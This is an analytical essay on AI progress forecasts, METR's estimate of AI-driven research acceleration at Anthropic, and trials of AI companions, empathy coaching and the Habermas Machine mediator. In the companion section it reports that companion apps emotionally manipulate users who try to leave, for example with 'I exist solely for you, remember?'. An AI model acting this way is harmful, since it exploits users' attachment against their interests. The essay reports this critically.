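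AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts this as a miss, along with Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Only one of its five settled forecasts came true, a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. But five is a small sample, and the site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions, which are probably less accurate than average.

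Scoring only hits and misses also treats a forecast that comes true three months late like one that never comes true. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), who writes about AI and its risks, looked at the size and direction of the errors instead. He found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the 18 months to October 2026. Things they expected within six months took six to 18 months. AI experts expected too little progress, and the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) expected even less.

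| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Task length that a model completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
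| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most but still guessed far too low on both tests. He had expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% only in 2030. He thinks he guessed too low partly because he misjudged how scores rise. If steady progress doubles a low score from 2% to 4%, the same amount of progress should raise a 10% score to 20%, not to 12%.

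Todd chose which forecasts to revisit and was scoring himself, so his review isn't neutral, though it does include points against his general argument. His guess of $225 billion for the leading developers' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and most forecasters were right that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. People underestimated models' abilities much more than they underestimated the effect on the economy.

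The most detailed optimistic forecast is *AI 2027* by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, concluded in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress on its measurable predictions was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, a pace at which an advance that the scenario places a year after its start takes 16 months. The scenario's revenue forecast was too low. It gave the largest AI company $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

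#### Mathematics

Forecasters were furthest off on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 published AI researchers were asked when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI appears to have solved one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

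Todd had given a result like this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He suspected that answering hard questions with known answers, as FrontierMath requires, was a long way from having new ideas. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted such a result, in July 2025. Marcus's clearest mistake was calling that forecast "pure fantasy".

These results are strong evidence against the idea that models can only recombine answers people already have. They are weaker evidence about models' general ability, because mathematics has unusually exact standards for success.

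### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. This is evidence against the view that scaling is already failing, since progress at the leading developers should then be slowing.

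The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they didn't have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it free use of their models.

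The published estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judges that the true figure could be near 1.3 or near 3.

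METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of progress in algorithms and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the evidence was open to several interpretations, so even a reader with full access might remain unsure.

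#### Another explanation

The pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist proposed a different cause in November 2026, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still in use. Progress across the industry roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but nearly all of the increase came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. In nostalgebraist's view, Anthropic's change could be the same one-time gain from reinforcement learning, arriving later. If AI were now speeding up research everywhere, one might expect the whole industry to have sped up a second time.

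METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation fairly well, and METR thinks other factors contributed to the change in late 2025. However, Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a skeptic could see one sudden jump and otherwise steady progress in the public models alone, but not once Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included.

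Both explanations contradict a forecast that progress has already stalled. A one-time gain would leave Anthropic progressing at a faster but steady rate, whereas progress could keep accelerating if AI is causing the speedup.

#### Well-specified tasks

METR's estimate covers tasks with a clear goal and a clear test of success, and METR is uncertain how closely these scores relate to broader ability in the real world. The newest models are also nearing the limit of what the tests can measure. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra explains that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, her median forecast for the end of the year had been 24 hours, and by March she already thought that was too low. Later in the year, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded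 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

Twice the progress on programming problems therefore doesn't mean that models are getting better twice as fast at, say, helping two brothers make up.

### The forecasts that followed

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, moved its forecasts much earlier. Its milestone is an AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. In August Daniel Kokotajlo, the member who expected this soonest, gave it an even chance of arriving before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect it in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks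 before 2028.

They take METR's report to mean that AI has sped up progress 1.7-fold. A simple way to get this figure is to take 80% of the measured speed-up, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 is about 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of such a figure by November. They then extended several trends, and most of the resulting dates fell between early 2027 and mid-2028.

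That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group names METR's report as its biggest single source. If nostalgebraist is right about the cause, several of the group's estimates fail together. One estimate that relies on how much faster Anthropic's staff feel they work gives a later date, mid-2028, and the group warns that such reports may be too optimistic. The forecasts have also changed quickly, so the dates could move later again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the date for an easier milestone, the automation of programming, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) hardly changed the group's dates. Three months later the group was talking about 2027.

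### What a run of failed forecasts proves

Counting failed predictions exaggerates the case against the next one, because ten people who wrongly predict a stall in the same year share one mistake. Counting years without a stall is better. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone in 2022 thought two views of AI progress were equally likely: one gives it a 30% chance of stalling in any given year, and the other gives it a 5% chance. The chance of a stall in the first year is then 17.5%. Four years without a stall are much likelier on the second view (81%) than on the first (24%), so the probability of the first view should fall from 50% to about 23%. The chance of a stall in the fifth year falls to about 11%. The record should make people more doubtful about the next predicted stall without leading them to rule it out.

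Skeptics often point out, correctly, that every exponential trend ends. This applies to AI because no developer can use more than all the world's chips. But it doesn't tell us when the growth will end, and a trend that must end someday may still have another thousandfold growth ahead of it. AI progress since 2022 also hasn't come from a single trend. As the returns to pretraining shrank, reinforcement learning accounted for much of the progress, and AI's own help with research may now be adding to it. A skeptic can be right about the limits of each method and still be wrong about total progress as long as developers keep finding new methods, which isn't guaranteed.

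Skeptics make a better argument when they name what will run short. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether a lack of compute for experiments could hold back research even when AI supplies plenty of labor. If AI has already roughly doubled the pace of research, the strongest versions of this argument are wrong, but a milder version, in which the shortage begins to slow research later, could still be right. Davidson also allows that some new methods may appear only at larger scales, which would make progress depend on ever bigger training runs.

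The reply about exponentials applies to optimists as well. Cotra points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She explains that compounding is hard to sustain because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to multiply researchers' work by more and more just to keep progress at its new pace.

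Both sides could now make forecasts that others can score. The AI Futures Project has nearly done so, since it should be fairly clear by the end of 2027 whether the AI researcher it predicted exists. A skeptic could respond by predicting that a lack of compute will make the best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise more slowly during 2027 than they did before reasoning models appeared in 2024.

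## Judging the trials of AI companions

No program can check whether a conversation helped a lonely person, so finding out requires trials on people. The trials so far have had seemingly contradictory results that can all be right, because the researchers measured different things, at different times, against different alternatives. In one trial, 15 minutes with a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with another person. In another, people who had a personal conversation with AI every day ended the month lonelier than people who carried on as usual.

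### Questions to ask of any trial

- Compared with what? A chatbot can look good next to an empty quarter of an hour and poor next to a new friend. If there is no comparison group at all, a fall in loneliness proves little, because people who join a study at a bad moment often feel better later anyway.
- For how long? A pleasant conversation may lift someone's mood for an hour without changing the month.
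- Measured how? Some questionnaires ask how lonely people feel right now, others how lonely they generally are.
- On whom? People who aren't lonely have little loneliness to lose.
- Who dropped out? Suppose that 100 people use a companion, and half of them become 10 points less lonely and half 10 points more. The average change is zero. If 20 of the people it made lonelier quit, the remaining 80 show an average improvement of 2.5 points.

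### Relief after a conversation

The best-known favorable evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). In April 2023, the researchers had online workers spend 15 minutes on one of several activities, including talking to a chatbot that ran on a version of GPT-3. The workers rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale just before and just after.

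| Activity | Before | After | Change as an effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 lower |
| Talking to a chatbot they believed was a person | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 lower |
| Talking to another participant | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 lower |
| Watching YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 lower (not statistically significant) |
| Doing nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 | 0.15 higher |

The chatbot reduced loneliness by about 11.7 points more than doing nothing, but 4.9 of those points come from the idle group getting lonelier. That group had to sit without a phone, a pet or anyone to talk to, which few people would choose to do with a free 15 minutes. The finding that the chatbot did about as well as a human is also imprecise, since only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to another participant. The team excluded about half of its 601 recruits, mostly for misremembering what the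 survey had asked, but the results held when it included them.

A year later the team ran a week-long version with GPT-4, which could now remember earlier conversations. One group talked to it for 15 minutes a day, while a control group only reported its loneliness. Over the week, average loneliness was 36.6 before a conversation and 30.7 after it.

The relief doesn't seem to have lasted until the next day. The chatbot group's average loneliness *before* its daily conversation was 36.6, while the control group's averages on three of the days were 37.1, 35.0 and 33.1. Loneliness fell gradually over the week in both groups, perhaps because people found it comforting to have someone ask every day. In a later review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas described the benefit as acute rather than durable (De Freitas, 2026).

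In the week-long trial, 23% of the chatbot group dropped out, compared with 14% of the control group. If the extra people who left would have scored 20 points lonelier than those who stayed, their absence would lower the chatbot group's average loneliness by about 2 points. On the same three days, the chatbot group scored between 3.2 and 4.2 points less lonely after its conversation than the control group, so dropout could explain a good part of that difference. The results were similar when the team included the dropouts, which makes this less of a concern.

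Another experiment tested what produces the relief. The team gave GPT-4 three sets of instructions, making it a caring companion, a formal assistant, or a tool that would only do sums, convert units and correct grammar. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and didn't fall at all with the tool. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71 out of 100 with the companion, 25 with the assistant and 12 with the tool. In the team's statistical model, feeling heard explained more of the relief than how competent participants found the chatbot. But they rated both right after the conversation, so people who came away in a good mood may have given high marks for everything.

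### What users say about their companions

Many users praise AI companions highly. De Freitas and colleagues found that almost a fifth of reviews of Replika, a popular companion app, mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive, compared with 64% of the others. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone in their lives except a family member. In another study, 3% of users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves. If it did so for even a fraction of them, that matters far more than a small improvement on a loneliness scale.

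Yet people who get nothing from an app are less likely to stay and be surveyed. People may also be wrong about what a companion has done for them. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. The more humanlike a person found Replika, the more they said it had helped their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.71 on the last day). But finding it humanlike had no significant relation to their scores on an 18-question scale of social health.

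On average, Replika users and word-game players didn't differ significantly in loneliness or social health. With 155 people finishing, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, so it rules out a large effect in either direction but not a modest one.

### A chatbot against a random student

Li's 2025 thesis, *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot*, describes a trial with a more demanding comparison. It became a journal article with four co-authors in 2026. The team randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to three groups. For two weeks, one group texted daily with Sam, a chatbot the team had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. Another texted a randomly chosen first-year student, and the third wrote one sentence a day in a journal.

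Only the students who texted a person became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot, Sam, eased loneliness no more than journaling did, though students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after writing, according to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*.

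Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners', so a lack of warmth can't explain the result. Li suspects that people also need to give support, and students did show far less empathy toward Sam than toward a person. Another possible explanation is that a fellow student can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students paired with a person exchanged contact details at the end.

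The comparison wasn't quite even. The human pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they started texting, which might well have helped them become friends. De Freitas also objects that it is unclear whether Sam could remember earlier conversations. But neither objection explains why two weeks with Sam reduced loneliness no more than writing a sentence a day did.

### Warmer and colder versions of one model

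Companies can make a chatbot friendlier. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials that tested how this affects people. The trials included a total of 3,534 UK adults and used Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B.

A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, another list of the same length, on about 16,000 pairs of replies. One reply in each pair was relationship-seeking, for instance because it joked, claimed experiences of its own or showed a personal interest in the user, and the other avoided such behavior. They adjusted the vector so that adding it to the model's numbers made relationship-seeking replies more likely, and subtracting it made the other kind more likely.

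The team could then set the model's warmth at five levels by subtracting all or half of the vector, leaving the model unchanged, or adding half or all of the vector. Written instructions could have had a similar effect, but users can persuade a model to ignore them. The steered model kept its manner even when users asked it to change.

In the main trial, 2,028 people talked to one of the five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The team also randomly assigned them to discuss either their emotional lives or UK policy, with a model that either did or didn't remember earlier conversations. About 91% of those who began finished the four weeks, and dropout didn't differ between the versions. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later.

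#### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually go together, but people can want something they don't enjoy. A gambler may feel strongly drawn to a slot machine that stopped being fun long ago, and many people keep picking up a phone that bores them.

After every conversation, participants rated how engaging the model was on a 100-point scale. The warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points higher by the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while those of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so about half of the change came from people finding the cold versions more engaging over time. They found the two equally helpful throughout.

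The team measured wanting mainly by separation distress, or how sad people felt each week that their conversations had finished. It averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions than with the cold ones, and it rose over the month, somewhat faster with the warm versions. People who had used a warm version were also nearly 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of all participants chose to say goodbye to the model. They were about twice as likely to do so as people who had talked to it only once.

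Kirk and colleagues tracked each person's ratings over time and found that 23% came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern they describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who talk to a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person will show this pattern. If the warm version discusses emotional matters and the cold one discusses policy, the estimate is one more person for every 11.

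I would read "dependency" cautiously here. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model for good, and sadness at a parting isn't the same as craving. The increased interest in future companionship is better evidence of wanting, and a single session didn't produce it.

#### Attachment without a benefit

Attachment isn't harmful in itself. De Freitas describes four signs of it in human relationships: staying close to someone, distress at separation, turning to them for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world. There is some evidence of all four in people who use AI companions, but De Freitas considers it weakest for the last, which is the one that would help a person's other relationships.

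In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt about 10 points more understood by the warm versions than by the cold ones. That feeling declined over the month for every version, slightly faster for the warm ones. Participants' mood was also a little better, by 2.5 points, after talking to a warm version, and this advantage shrank too.

After four weeks, neither emotional nor social health differed measurably between people with warm and cold versions of the AI. For social health, which combined loneliness and social connectedness, the estimated difference was 0.04 standard deviations (95% interval from 0.02 worse to 0.10 better). That estimate is precise, but it compares one kind of AI with another, so it would look the same if both had helped equally or harmed equally.

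The team compared people who talked with an AI for a month with people in a separate trial who had only one session. Emotional health was no better after a month of emotional conversations than after one session, but it was slightly better, by 0.09 standard deviations, after a month of policy debates. This evidence is weaker because the team hadn't randomly assigned people between the two trials. Within the main trial, where assignment was random, people who discussed emotional matters also ended up very slightly worse off than those who discussed policy. Spending ten minutes a day talking about one's troubles with an AI may not be worthwhile.

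#### Models are getting warmer

People liked the model and became attached to it most when Kirk and colleagues added half the vector, and adding all of it put them off. The team then had an AI grader score 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking on a 10-point scale. The scores rose by almost a point a year. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama with 0.28 of the vector added, which is over halfway from the unsteered model to the most appealing version.

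One likely cause is that developers train models on people's ratings of short conversations. Those ratings reflect the 11-point advantage in the first session but not its later decline. Some companion apps also encourage attachment more directly. De Freitas cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" People may then stay partly to look after the companion, as they would a friend in distress.

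### A month with an ordinary chatbot

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a four-week trial by researchers from MIT and OpenAI, in which 981 people used ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, other set topics or anything they liked. Neither the mode nor the topic had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

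People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse on all four measures. This doesn't establish that heavy use was the cause, because the researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation but not the amount. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also talk to the chatbot more. Participants were on average less lonely at the end than at the start, but this can't be credited to ChatGPT because every group used it, leaving no group without it for comparison. De Freitas and colleagues saw a similar fall in loneliness among people who only filled in a daily survey.

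The largest trial did have a control group that carried on as usual. Fréget, Reshef and Senik, in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day for 28 days with an AI tool of their choice. They became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and their contact with other people fell. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that they ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family in person, even though they enjoyed the conversations.

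With 12,365 people, a trial can detect a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations, so the harm could be real but too small for most people to notice. It is also unclear how much of the harm the AI caused. The control group had no daily task, and going over one's personal life every day for a month might lower people's mood even without a chatbot. Fréget thinks some conversations may prolong rumination, which fits the slightly worse emotional health that Kirk and colleagues found after emotional conversations. A third group that kept a diary, like the one in Li's trial, would have helped to separate the effect of the chatbot from that of daily reflection.

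All these trials assign people conversations they might not have sought. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), based on a 28-day ChatGPT trial with the same mix of topics and voices, suggests that AI support compares well only when people choose it, though it shifts their preferences even when they don't. Trials that assign conversations may therefore understate what willing users gain. Still, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports the opposite kind of trial, in which ordinary users gave up AI for two weeks, and its results were in the same direction as those of the French trial.

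### A year on Character.AI

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters, including friends, mentors and romantic partners. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 of its users, only 439 of whom responded to a second survey about a year later. Those who used the chatbots more intensively at follow-up spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

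Losing 63% of the participants is a serious problem, though most of them didn't refuse to continue. About 700 of the 743 missing people had stopped using the website where the team recruited them. But intensive users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return, so the survey lost many of the users it most needed. Zhang and colleagues applied a standard statistical correction, which can adjust for differences they had measured but can't be relied on to adjust for others.

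The study has a second weakness, which a better response rate wouldn't have fixed. The team measured time with other people only at follow-up, so it can't tell whether chatbots reduced that time or people with less company turned to chatbots. How intensively people used chatbots at the start had no direct relation to their well-being a year later, and the indirect link through time with others is tiny. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of use would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route.

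Loneliness may be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. Hedrih (2026) describes another 12-month study, of adults in four English-speaking countries, in which loneliness seemed to lead people to chatbots, and using them for company seemed to make the loneliness worse.

### Why the results differ

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, single conversation | 15 minutes | Doing nothing, YouTube or a person | Lower right afterwards, about as much as with a person |
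| De Freitas and colleagues, daily conversations | 7 days | A daily survey | Lower after each conversation, with no sign of building up |
| Li | 14 days | A journal or a fellow student | Same as the journal, worse than the student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 21 days | Word games | No significant difference |
| MIT and OpenAI | 28 days | Other ways of using ChatGPT | No significant difference |
| Kirk and colleagues | 4 weeks | Colder versions of the same model | No measurable difference (loneliness and connectedness combined) |
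| Fréget and colleagues | 28 days | Life as usual | Higher |

Differences in when the trials measured outcomes explain much of the disagreement. The clear benefits all appear within minutes of a conversation. When researchers asked weeks later, they found no benefit or slight harm. De Freitas cites one exception, a six-week trial in which college students who used a wellness-oriented companion became less lonely than students without it and felt more connected to their university. A product designed to support students' well-being may help in ways that a general chatbot doesn't, or the trial may have overstated the benefit by comparing the companion with no activity at all.

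The comparison group explains why a chatbot can match a human stranger in one trial and lose to one in another. A stranger is still a stranger after a single 15-minute conversation, but over two weeks a fellow student can become someone to have lunch with. A human partner has more to offer as the trial gets longer, while a chatbot offers much the same on day 14 as on day 1.

These trials provide little evidence about heavy use. Ten minutes a day for three weeks comes to three and a half hours, and Kirk and colleagues' participants spent at most about that long with the model over the whole month. De Freitas cites interviews with Replika users whose daily sessions lasted from minutes to hours. Some of them would talk to Replika for as long in a day or two as participants talked to the AI in a whole trial. Information about such heavy users comes almost entirely from surveys, which can't separate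 cause from effect.

### The objection about isolated people

Most participants in these trials had other people in their lives. The average student in Li's trial rarely felt very lonely, and first-year students meet new people constantly. Elizabeth Dunn, the trial's senior author, accepts that companions could still be valuable for more isolated people, such as some of the elderly.

An average can hide such a benefit. Suppose that one participant in ten is badly isolated and gains half a standard deviation from a warm companion, which is a large improvement, while nobody else gains anything. The average gain would be 0.05 standard deviations, well inside the range that Kirk and colleagues couldn't rule out.

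Some evidence supports the objection. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot program in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used an AI chatbot and reported less loneliness. These are the right kind of participants, but the result doesn't show what would have happened without the program, and some of the improvement may have come from the attention of the staff who ran it.

Surveys, by contrast, link the use of AI for company to loneliness and low well-being. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a survey of 1,131 Character.AI users in which intensive use was associated with low well-being among people who had few friends and relatives to confide in. The link was strongest for those who mainly wanted company. *Relationship between use of AI conversation tools and loneliness discovered* (Bükow, 2025) reports on a survey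 of nearly 3,300 adults in Germany, which found that people who regularly chat with AI about everyday life are often lonelier and more withdrawn than those who don't. But isolated people have low well-being whether or not they use AI, and people going through a difficult time have more reason to look for company. These surveys would show the same pattern if companions helped a little but attracted people who were already struggling.

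In the randomized trial from MIT and OpenAI, among people who socialized little to begin with, those assigned to personal conversations socialized slightly less by the end. This is only a hint, because the effect was very small and was one of many the researchers examined, some of which would have turned up by chance.

Settling the question would take a trial that recruits isolated people, follows them for months, and measures their contact with others as well as their feelings. It would also need a fair comparison. De Freitas and colleagues cite a program in which trained callers phoned people two to five times a week, for about ten minutes at a time, and reduced their loneliness within four weeks. An AI companion should have to do better than such callers where a town can pay for them, but only better than no calls for people whom nobody is going to call. Whether a stronger model would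 meet either standard more easily is a separate question.

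## Judging AI that helps people connect with each other

In Li's trial, texting another student eased loneliness, but texting a chatbot didn't. AI might therefore do more good by helping people connect with each other than by keeping them company. It can coach someone for a difficult conversation, mediate between people who disagree, facilitate a live group discussion, or introduce strangers and translate between them.

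AI that helps people connect can be judged by whether they reach agreement, have a good conversation, or form a lasting relationship. Two neighbors might sign a compromise about a fence and each feel that the other listened, but no longer greet each other a year later. People sometimes agree just to stop dealing with each other, and old friends can disagree about politics for forty years. Researchers often cite loneliness or division as the reason for their work but measure agreement or the quality of one conversation, usually between strangers on a single day.

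### Coaching people to comfort each other

When people don't know who wrote a reply to someone in trouble, they often judge a language model's reply as more empathic than a person's. But most people feel less heard once they learn that a comforting message came from AI. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by using AI to teach people to write better replies themselves.

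In the Lend an Ear experiment, 968 US adults each had three four-minute text conversations with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model played someone with a problem, such as a lost job or a parent with cancer. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get feedback from an AI coach between conversations, watch two short videos by a human coach, do both, or get no training.

The coach was also GPT-4o, with different instructions. It read the conversation, wrote about 120 words of feedback and answered follow-up questions. It encouraged participants to acknowledge the other person's feelings, show that they had understood and ask to hear more. It discouraged them from giving unrequested advice, talking about themselves or dismissing the other person's feelings. GPT-4o then graded the conversations on these six habits, and the overall score was the total for the good habits minus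 the total for the bad ones.

| Training | Effect size compared with no training | Participants who reliably improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.9% |
| Videos | 0.55 | 9.0% |
| AI coach | 0.98 | 21.6% |
| Both | 1.26 | 26.3% |

The last column counts people whose scores rose by more than measurement error could easily explain. The average gain from coaching was large, but nearly four in five coached people didn't clearly improve. The effect size also depends on the standard deviation used to calculate it. The coach raised scores by 2.9 points, and dividing that by the standard deviation of scores in the first conversation, 4.1 points, would give an effect size of about 0.7.

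GPT-4o did both the coaching and the grading, so participants may have learned only to give replies that it scores highly. To check this, Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare pairs of conversations and choose the one more likely to make someone feel heard. When GPT-4o's scores differed by one point, the raters chose the higher-scoring conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance. When the scores differed by five points, they chose it 73% of the time. The researchers conclude that an observer would prefer a coached participant's replies about two-thirds of the time, but the curve they fitted to the raters' choices gives only about 58% for a gap of 2.9 points. The improvement seems real, but people would notice it less than the effect size suggests.

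People's ratings of their own empathy had almost no relation to how well they did. After their conversations, 87% said they had shown that they understood the other person, while GPT-4o judged that only 9% had done so effectively. Coaching therefore looks promising, since many people apparently feel sympathy and lack only the words for it. They also didn't simply repeat what the coach suggested. Those who had only the AI coach reused one of its full recommended phrases in just 1.3% of conversations.

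The experiment didn't test whether the skill carried over to real relationships. Participants practiced in a single session of about 20 minutes with an AI partner instructed to act as if it wanted to be heard. A real friend who has lost a job may well want advice or money instead. Kumar and colleagues limit their findings to strangers, acquaintances and colleagues, because spouses and close friends have a shared history that changes what counts as comforting. A better test would be to coach one member of each couple and ask the other some weeks later whether they felt better understood.

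### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, named after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher who wrote about how people reach mutual understanding by talking. A Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The team tested it on groups of up to five people, who never spoke to each other directly. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure:

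1. Each person writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a number of candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how much each person would agree with each candidate, based on that person's opinion, and turns these predictions into a ranking for each person.
4. The system uses the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election. The group members see the leading candidates and rank them for real.
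5. Each person writes a critique of the winning statement.
6. The models use the critiques to produce revised statements. The group ranks these too, then chooses between the original winner and the revised one.

A single question takes about 15 minutes. When the team removed parts of the system to see what each contributed, the simulated election mattered most for how much people liked the statements.

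An invented case shows how such an election works. Five people rank three statements: one for a change, one against it, and a compromise. Two people put "for" first and "against" last, two do the reverse, and the fifth puts the compromise first. In head-to-head contests, the compromise beats each of the others by three votes to two. It wins even though only one person liked it best. (The machine's voting rule, the Schulze method, also settles cases in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

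The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK. According to Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, they ran in April and May 2023 and used versions of Chinchilla, the 2022 model from the scaling-law research, that the team had trained further for this task. Zaghouani (2026) reports in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* that more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. But the machine wrote a statement in seconds, while the people playing mediator needed several minutes.

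Groups were also less divided after using the machine, whereas Tessler's team found no such change when people only shared their opinions with each other. Sharoff notes that people moved toward the majority's position more often than toward the minority's. But the revised statements gave the minority's views more than proportional weight, so dissenters could find their objections in the final text and still end up closer to the rest of the group.

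### Whether agreement is the right aim

In all of these results, success means agreement. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* objects that the designers decided, before anyone logged on, that democracy should aim at consensus. Volpe's *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?* questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator can produce. According to Zaghouani, Volpe also argues that Habermas himself never wanted consensus to be the organizing goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández's *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025) adds that the machine gives people a secondary role in their own discussion.

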